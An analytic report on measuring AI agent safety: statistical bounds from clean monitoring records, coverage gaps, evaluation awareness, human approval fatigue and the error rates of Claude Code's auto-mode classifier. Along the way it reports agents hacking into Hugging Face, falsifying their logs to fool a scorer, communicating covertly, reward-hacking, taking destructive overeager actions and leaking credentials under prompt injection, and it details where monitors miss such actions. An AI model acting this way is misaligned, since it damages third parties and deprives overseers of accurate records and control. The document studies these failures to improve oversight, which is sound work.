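Let *p* be the chance that a single trajectory contains the event. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. If trajectories are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* trajectories contains the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

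(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

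With no events in 10 million trajectories, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10 million. This is a limit on what the data can exclude, not an estimate, so the true rate may well be zero. Smaller tests give looser bounds. Bühler and colleagues' set of rules raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

The rule of three also assumes that the observer would notice the event. Medical researchers face this problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a monitor catches a share *s* of the events, the chance that a trajectory contains an event and sets off an alarm is *sp*. If no alarm goes off in *n* trajectories, the rule's upper bound on *sp* is 3/*n*,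 so the bound on *p* is 3/(*sn*).

For 10 million trajectories without an alarm, this gives:

| Share of events the monitor catches | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10 million |
| One in ten | 3 in a million |
| None | No bound |

If the monitor catches one event in ten, the chance that it misses all of 28 events is 0.9^28, or about 5%. A clean record therefore doesn't rule out 28 cases of scheming in those five months. Twenty-eight in 10 million is a low rate, but a company would want to know about them.

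OpenAI's figures are therefore much weaker evidence about scheming than the number of trajectories suggests, because nobody knows what share of real scheming its monitor catches. Reading a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed wouldn't be enough to find out. If researchers read 3,000 and found no scheming, the rule of three implies that the monitor probably missed no more than one case per 1,000 sessions, which still allows 10,000 in 10 million. Researchers can also plant cases and count how many the monitor catches, as OpenAI does in its deliberate tests. If it caught all of 100 planted cases, it would probably miss no more than 3% of similar cases. That limit may not apply to real scheming, because a scheming model may not act like the staff who wrote the cases.

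Another weakness of the 3/*n* figure is that it assumes independent trials. In the cohort study, probing occurred in 18% of tasks. If every task had carried that same independent chance, an agent would have had about a 3% chance of getting through 18 tasks without probing, so about six of the 200 agents would never have probed. In fact 128 never did, and the other 72 probed in an average of almost nine tasks each. When events cluster like this, 3,600 tasks contain less information than 3,600 independent trials. The same may be true of trajectories that come from a handful of models and many similar requests, in which case 3/*n* is too low.

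The count also has to restart whenever conditions change, for example when the model is replaced or gets access to payments.

### Activity outside the record

According to OpenAI, the monitor covers all but less than 0.1% of traffic, and the gap exists mainly because some staff run agents in custom or local setups. The gap hardly matters if those trajectories resemble the rest, but they may not. An agent in a custom setup may have unusual permissions, or an employee may have arranged the setup because the standard version got in the way. Out of 10 million trajectories, up to 10,000 could be uncovered, and the clean record puts no limit on the number of events in them. Even with a perfect monitor, the rule of three allows up to about three expected events in the covered traffic, while the uncovered trajectories could contain hundreds.

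The share covered also depends on what counts as traffic. OpenAI's figure describes coding agents that its employees use for work. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models had reduced safeguards. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A company could monitor 99.9% of its coding sessions and still know little about its test runs, where agents may have more powerful tools and harder tasks.

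Privacy rules deliberately remove other activity. Anthropic's published usage data, for example, omits small clusters. If only three laboratories in the world let an agent operate chemical equipment, a minimum cluster size would probably remove all three from the published results, even though their safeguards need special attention. The gap mainly affects outsiders, since Anthropic's own safety staff can see small clusters.

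OpenAI's research on customer conversations excludes more conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Some people who use temporary chats may have something to hide, and many others value their privacy. Researchers can't tell from the remaining conversations whether models behave differently with either group. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of the traffic they kept.

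### Models that suspect a test

Developers can fill some of these gaps with tests, where they can record everything and don't have to wait for rare situations. But a model may behave better when its inputs look like a test, so test results may overstate how well it behaves in real use.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two measurements of evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is when a model mentions in its reasoning or answer, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is whether it can tell tests from real use when asked. The two results can differ, since a model might be able to recognise a test but never think about it. Neither measurement proves that the suspicion changed what the model did, although OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some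 alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured both kinds in GPT-5.2. They gave another instance of the model complete trajectories and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified traditional tests correctly at least 98.9% of the time, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly because people really were trying the model out or asking for homework help. Without being asked, the model seldom wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

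OpenAI responded by building tests from real conversations. Its researchers take a recent conversation, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model reply to the same messages. They count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and use those rates to predict how often each kind will occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

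A test can be hard to recognise and still be inaccurate. OpenAI could check the accuracy of its simulation because it later released the models. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as about 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by at least that factor since the previous model, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. Among the kinds of forbidden content for which a comparison was possible, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

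But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Its worst prediction was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which suggests that better engineering would help.

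Simulation is harder for agents because their next step depends on what their tools return. A new model can't safely repeat an old task on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 trajectories from its own employees, OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had no other information, its results were easy to spot, and another model picked the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original trajectory, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

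None of these methods reliably captures the rarest events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need to write their own tests for those events, but these are the tests that models most easily recognise as tests.

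Such tests may improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from November 2026, compares how often the model voices suspicion in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt, which its developers think may be a good habit. The task itself may also make a model suspicious, but the British case study argues that this does little harm if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

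A model that suspects it is being tested will not necessarily behave better. The agents in the July incident knew that someone would score their work, and much of what they did was aimed at cheating the scoring. A monitor designed around their behaviour might mainly target cheating that would be much less common where nobody scores the work.

### Records that agents have altered

All of these methods assume that the log shows what happened. That assumption failed in the July incident. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 of them, or just over 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. At least 20% of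 the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering.

The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and showed no sign of trying to fool people. They didn't alter their written reasoning, which is how the investigators know their aim. The damage to this record was therefore probably slight. But careful falsifications would be the hardest to find, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that they missed some. Only weeks earlier, METR's collection had contained no agent that had effectively erased evidence in its logs, so a designer might reasonably have treated transcripts as reliable.

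Ordinary technical faults removed more of the record than the agents did. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the environment had restarted. The investigators could estimate how much was missing because they had a second source, a message board on which the agents had communicated without permission. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any developer with two separate records of the same events could measure coverage this way.

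The choice of transcripts also mattered, because a sample of agents that took part in an attack can show how they did it, but not what share of agents took part or why others stayed out. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the board, and some of these transcripts were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report as the data improved.

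The obvious remedy for falsified logs is a record that the agent can't change. Recording system calls from outside the agent, as Bühler and colleagues do, would reveal a command that differs from the one in the transcript. However, the recorder has to be out of the agent's reach, and some of the July agents gained control of software outside their own containers. Immediately copying the records to a separate machine that accepts additions but no changes would make tampering harder.

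The investigators had too much text for three people to read, a problem that affects nearly all the work described so far. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. This was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but doubt that they would have detected it.

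OpenAI also uses one of its own models to monitor its own agents. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the severity of its 44 incidents, seven of which came from tests or use of Claude Opus 4.7. These arrangements may be sound, and a capable model is probably better than a weak one at spotting another model's tricks. But a model that overlooks a certain kind of misbehaviour when it acts may also overlook it when it reviews. The resulting count would then be too low, and monitoring more traffic would not correct it.

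Researchers can reduce this risk by having a model from another developer repeat the analysis, or by using fixed rules. Jiang and Colditz scored their logs by rule, had a separate model score every task, and had a person check a random sample of 50 tasks without seeing the earlier scores. The person agreed with the rules on all 50. They could score by rule because "opened a file outside the folder" is simple to define. Nobody has a comparable rule for scheming, so counts of scheming still depend on a model's judgement.

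## Human approval of agent actions

An approval prompt relies on a person's judgement instead of a model's. It prevents harm only if the person reads the request, understands it and refuses when they should. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic reasoned that the average user, a developer who could read commands, would probably judge them accurately. This assumption concerned what users knew, not whether they would keep reading the prompts, which Anthropic measured only after launch.

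### From manual to automatic approval

Anthropic reported that users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention to each approval prompt as they saw more of them. Usage data showed that they approved about 93% of the prompts.

Anthropic first tried to reduce the number of approval prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which the agent can run commands without approval, as long as it changes only files in the project folder and connects only to approved servers. Anything else still triggers a prompt. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, though they have more reason to.

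Many users had found their own ways to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A sizable minority of those using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that began with "python". Strict prompting can therefore protect people less than milder prompting would, because they switch it off.

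Developers then moved most approval decisions from the user to a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one in March, and OpenAI released a similar one, Auto-review, in April. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval under the old system, but the monitor approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

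### What an approval rate can show

A 93% approval rate suggests that people approve requests without reading them, but it doesn't prove it, because most requests may deserve approval. OpenAI's monitor evaluates every request it receives and still approves about 99% of them.

Suppose that two of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user refuses both, along with 68 harmless requests she doesn't want, such as edits to the wrong file. A careless user approves both dangerous requests and refuses 70 harmless ones. Both users have an approval rate of 93%. In general, if *b* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, the overall approval rate is

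(1 − *b*) × (approval rate for harmless prompts) + *b* × (approval rate for dangerous prompts)

When dangerous requests make up 0.2% of all requests (*b* = 0.2%), the overall approval rate differs by only 0.2 percentage points between people who refuse every dangerous request and people who approve every one, so it almost entirely measures how people treat harmless requests.

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. This shows that people are willing to say no, but the difference between the two rates doesn't establish whether they read the permission prompts. A plan is more likely to need changes than a single command, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for them.

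Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

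Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how carefully they reviewed actions. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits. But many people are unlikely to say they are careless when they are not, so the 64% is reasonable evidence that inattention is common.

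Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had not given users enough information. Some reports fall into both groups. A prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. If the command runs a script, the prompt doesn't display the script's contents, which may be dangerous. These reports can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented.

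### Planting a dangerous command

The direct way to test whether people read prompts is to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic's planted-command study, published in August 2026, did this with 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% refused. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command caused no damage because the research vendor had changed only the text of the prompt.

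Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands to 943.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, since the testers knew as much about commands at the end as at the beginning. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

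Fatigue during the session also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have recognised the danger. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm, in which case the result is weak evidence of how they would act at work. A designer would need to know which of these reasons applied, because fewer prompts might help people who are tired of them, but people who don't recognise a dangerous command need a better explanation of what it does.

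With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting adds more uncertainty, because the testers had little at stake and Anthropic was testing its own product, reporting the result in a post that announced the product would become the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside Anthropic's separate measurement on its employees' traffic in March, when auto mode blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions.

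Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's accompanying claims about prompt injection.

People did much better in an experiment outside Anthropic, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that the user had not authorised. Those who approved actions one by one refused about 60% of the unauthorised requests, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%). They had fewer prompts to read than many of Anthropic's testers, and supervising the agent was their whole task. They also had good reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions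 were unauthorised. Neither experiment gives a reliable refusal rate for programmers at work, but the gap between them suggests that the rate depends heavily on the conditions.

The same experiment tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity than those who approved actions individually.

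Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where people had something to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode than harmless sessions with manual approval, auto mode would look safer than it was.

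### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Before auto mode existed, many users already let the agent run without approving its actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions.

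Anthropic's main interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently. They let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. The company adds in a footnote that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from a change in how people refuse actions. A new user can reject an action at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt the agent.

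The reasons for interrupting only weakly support the idea that these users are guarding against harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch for mistakes will sometimes notice dangers too, but an agent can delete a folder before anyone can react.

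The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To separate the explanations, Anthropic could follow the same users over time and compare how often they interrupt the agent on tasks of similar difficulty. It could also simulate a harmful action in sessions without approval prompts and count how many users stop the agent in time.

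### Whether rules should require approval

Anthropic concludes from its usage data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because the rule would make its product slower to use.

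The argument against approving every action is still strong, and the planted-command study supports it better than the interruption data do. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, so someone approving every call would see about 124 reversible calls for each irreversible one. Testers in the planted-command study refused very few dangerous commands after only 50 prompts.

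There is less evidence for the alternative, in which people watch the agent and intervene. Anthropic's study has no comparable test showing that they will catch a dangerous action. The data on experienced users also come almost entirely from programming, where people can test and review work before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

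European law does not impose the rule that Anthropic warns against. The AI Act's provision on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. Providers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons", with oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.

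Article 14 does require approval for one kind of decision. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Requiring approval for a specific decision with serious consequences for a person is very different from requiring it for every step an agent takes.

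*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether people "effectively" oversee an AI system, from simple checklists to expensive empirical tests. Claude Code's original approval prompts would have done well on a checklist, because a person had to approve each risky action and could stop the agent at any time. An empirical test could still reveal that the person was not reading the prompts, for example by planting a command they should reject. Regulators could ask for the result of such a test, ideally from someone other than the company selling the system.

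Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. Awareness may not be enough to change behavior. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about incidents were less careful with approvals, although knowing about incidents is not the same as knowing about one's own bias.

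### Where approval is worth asking for

Approval is most likely to work when requests are rare, the action can't be undone, and the person understands what they are approving. For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers three times a day could show an accountant the supplier, the amount and the invoice before each payment, with a warning that the transfer is final. The accountant knows the suppliers and has time to check three invoices. The company could occasionally add a fake invoice to test whether the accountant still reads them.

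In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of programmers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Those who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to examine. Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

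Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they make approval decisions. They recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, and that developers distinguish between what the agent is allowed to do and what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A system that learned from those approvals would stop asking about the actions that users had been approving without reading the prompts.

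A monitor can help by leaving fewer decisions to the user. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's example, only three of 10,000 actions led to a question for the user. A prompt that appears rarely, and only after a monitor has objected, deserves much more attention than a routine one. But a user who has left the agent alone for an hour may have to work out what it was doing before they can answer. The planted-command study did not test prompts of this kind.

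Some users would find even a rare approval prompt too technical. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, whom it did not expect to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them, so it relied on a fixed boundary. In the original version, the agent ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that could access the folder the user had chosen but not the user's other files. Stored passwords were kept outside the virtual machine, and no part of the system could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a tired user can approve a command that then runs outside the sandbox.

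Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of containment to the user's ability to supervise. It chose that strength based on general expectations about what developers and office workers know, but supervision also depends on whether users read the commands they approve. The testers who approved the planted commands were developers too. A fixed boundary might therefore also suit many programmers, at least for work that doesn't require access to the rest of their machine.

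## Setting a monitor's thresholds from real traffic

Where a fixed boundary would stop too much useful work, a developer can have a monitor approve actions instead, but then has to decide how much evidence of harm the monitor should require before blocking an action. Requiring less evidence lets less harm through but stops more harmless work. Claude Code's auto mode is a good case to study because Anthropic reported both kinds of error in March 2026 and described the data behind them.

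### From incidents to block rules

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. Besides the deleted branches described earlier, the log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to restructure a live database. When a user told a third agent to "cancel my job", it looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to a colleague.

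Auto mode has more than twenty default block rules, which closely follow the log. One forbids changing shared jobs that the agent did not create. Another forbids searching stored credentials for ones that work, which an agent in the log did after a login error. A designer without the log would probably have thought of theft and sabotage, but perhaps not of an agent confusing two jobs with similar names. Like other incident lists, though, the log includes only incidents that someone noticed.

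Usage data influenced which actions the monitor checks. Many users had written broad approval rules that would have let the most dangerous commands bypass the monitor, so Claude Code suspends the broad rules it recognises when a user switches to auto mode. It still allows file reads and searches without a check because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder because users can review them and undo them through version control. Almost everything else goes to the monitor, including most commands and any change to files elsewhere on the machine.

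### A cautious first stage and a slower second one

The monitor is a classifier built on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool results. Anthropic tried other combinations on a set of real overeager actions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

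The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action goes ahead at once. If it does, the second stage reads the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. For example, the first stage might flag an agent's command to delete a folder simply because it deletes something. The second stage might then find that the agent had created the folder a few minutes earlier and let the command run.

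Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, used to measure the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks). The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

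| Test set | Type of error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but with it the monitor also misses real overeager actions about two and a half times as often. Some increase was almost inevitable because the second stage reviews only what the first has flagged. It can clear a dangerous action by mistake, but it can't catch one that the first stage let through.

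In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it found made the classifier worse overall.

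A monitor will miss some other harmful actions at any threshold. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic notes that a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes detects nothing unusual when the instruction comes from the user. In that case, containment has to stop the theft.

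### How much 52 cases can establish

With both stages running, a designer who had tested the monitor only on artificial attacks would have expected it to miss 57 of every 1,000 harmful actions. The real cases suggest it would miss about 170, roughly three times as many.

The two sets also contain different behaviours, which may explain much of the gap. Sending passwords to an unknown server looks wrong whatever the user asked for, but deleting a branch is wrong only if the user didn't want it deleted, and consent is hard for the classifier to judge. The 5.7% may therefore be a fair estimate for data theft but a poor one for overeager behaviour, and Anthropic itself calls the 17% "the honest number".

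The 17% miss rate is imprecise, however, because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions. Auto mode missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 misses out of 52, which is impossible in a single run, so the published rates may be averages over several runs, and the interval is only a rough guide. The false-positive rate, which measures how often auto mode blocked Anthropic employees' harmless actions, is much more precise. It comes from 10,000 calls, so chance could shift it by only about 0.1 percentage points either way.

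Two facts suggest that the true miss rate was higher than 17%. People had noticed all 52 actions, so the set leaves out any that were too subtle to notice. Anthropic also used the same actions to tune the first stage and to compare the combinations of input, and a classifier usually does somewhat worse on cases that weren't used to design it.

An independent test produced far worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits, such as how much to change, were not. They judged 253 actions that altered something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so changing the threshold would not have affected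 them. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. They chose tasks that test the classifier where it is weakest, and ordinary programming contains fewer of them. But their results show that a monitor's error rate depends on the mix of work it is used on. A company whose staff often give agents vague instructions about shared systems shouldn't assume that Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% will apply to it. It would have to measure the monitor's error rates on its own traffic.

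Anthropic has improved the classifier since March, partly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic added these facts after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

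### Precision and the base rate

A monitor's precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful. It can't be calculated from the error rates alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful.

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* actions, *bN* are harmful and the monitor blocks *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the monitor blocks *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the harmful blocked actions by all blocked actions gives

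precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Auto mode's results in March give *d* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004. Anthropic's post contains no value for *b*, so both base rates in this table are assumptions.

| In a million actions | If 1 in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful actions caught | 830 | About 8 |
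| Harmful actions missed | 170 | About 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| Precision | About 17% | About 0.2% |

In the first case, about one in six blocked actions is harmful. (This precision matches the 17% miss rate only by coincidence.) In the second case, about one in 500 is harmful, although the monitor and its test results are the same.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out this problem for software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

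Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends less on how well it recognises intrusions than on how well it suppresses false alarms. The same is true of auto mode. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful action would raise its precision from 17% to 20%. Cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it from 17% to about 67%.

The base rate in Axelsson's example was also an assumption, and he called for researchers to measure it. Counting alarms would not be enough to measure the base rate for auto mode. If harmful actions rose from zero to 1 in 1,000, the share of actions blocked would rise from 0.40% to about 0.48%, and that increase is within the uncertainty of the false-positive rate.

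Reviewing a random sample of the blocked actions would work better. Suppose the monitor blocks 4,826 actions in a million and reviewers find that 17.2% of their sample were harmful. The monitor has then caught about 830 harmful actions, and if it misses 17% of harmful actions, there were about 1,000 in all. Any miss rate from 9% to 30% gives a total between about 910 and 1,190, so uncertainty about the miss rate changes the estimate surprisingly little. The estimate would still leave out any type of harm that the monitor never catches.

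Without such a review, a count of blocked actions is easy to misread. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, had included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one. The blocked actions at Gusto may well have been dangerous, but someone would have to review them to find out.

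### What to change once the base rate is known

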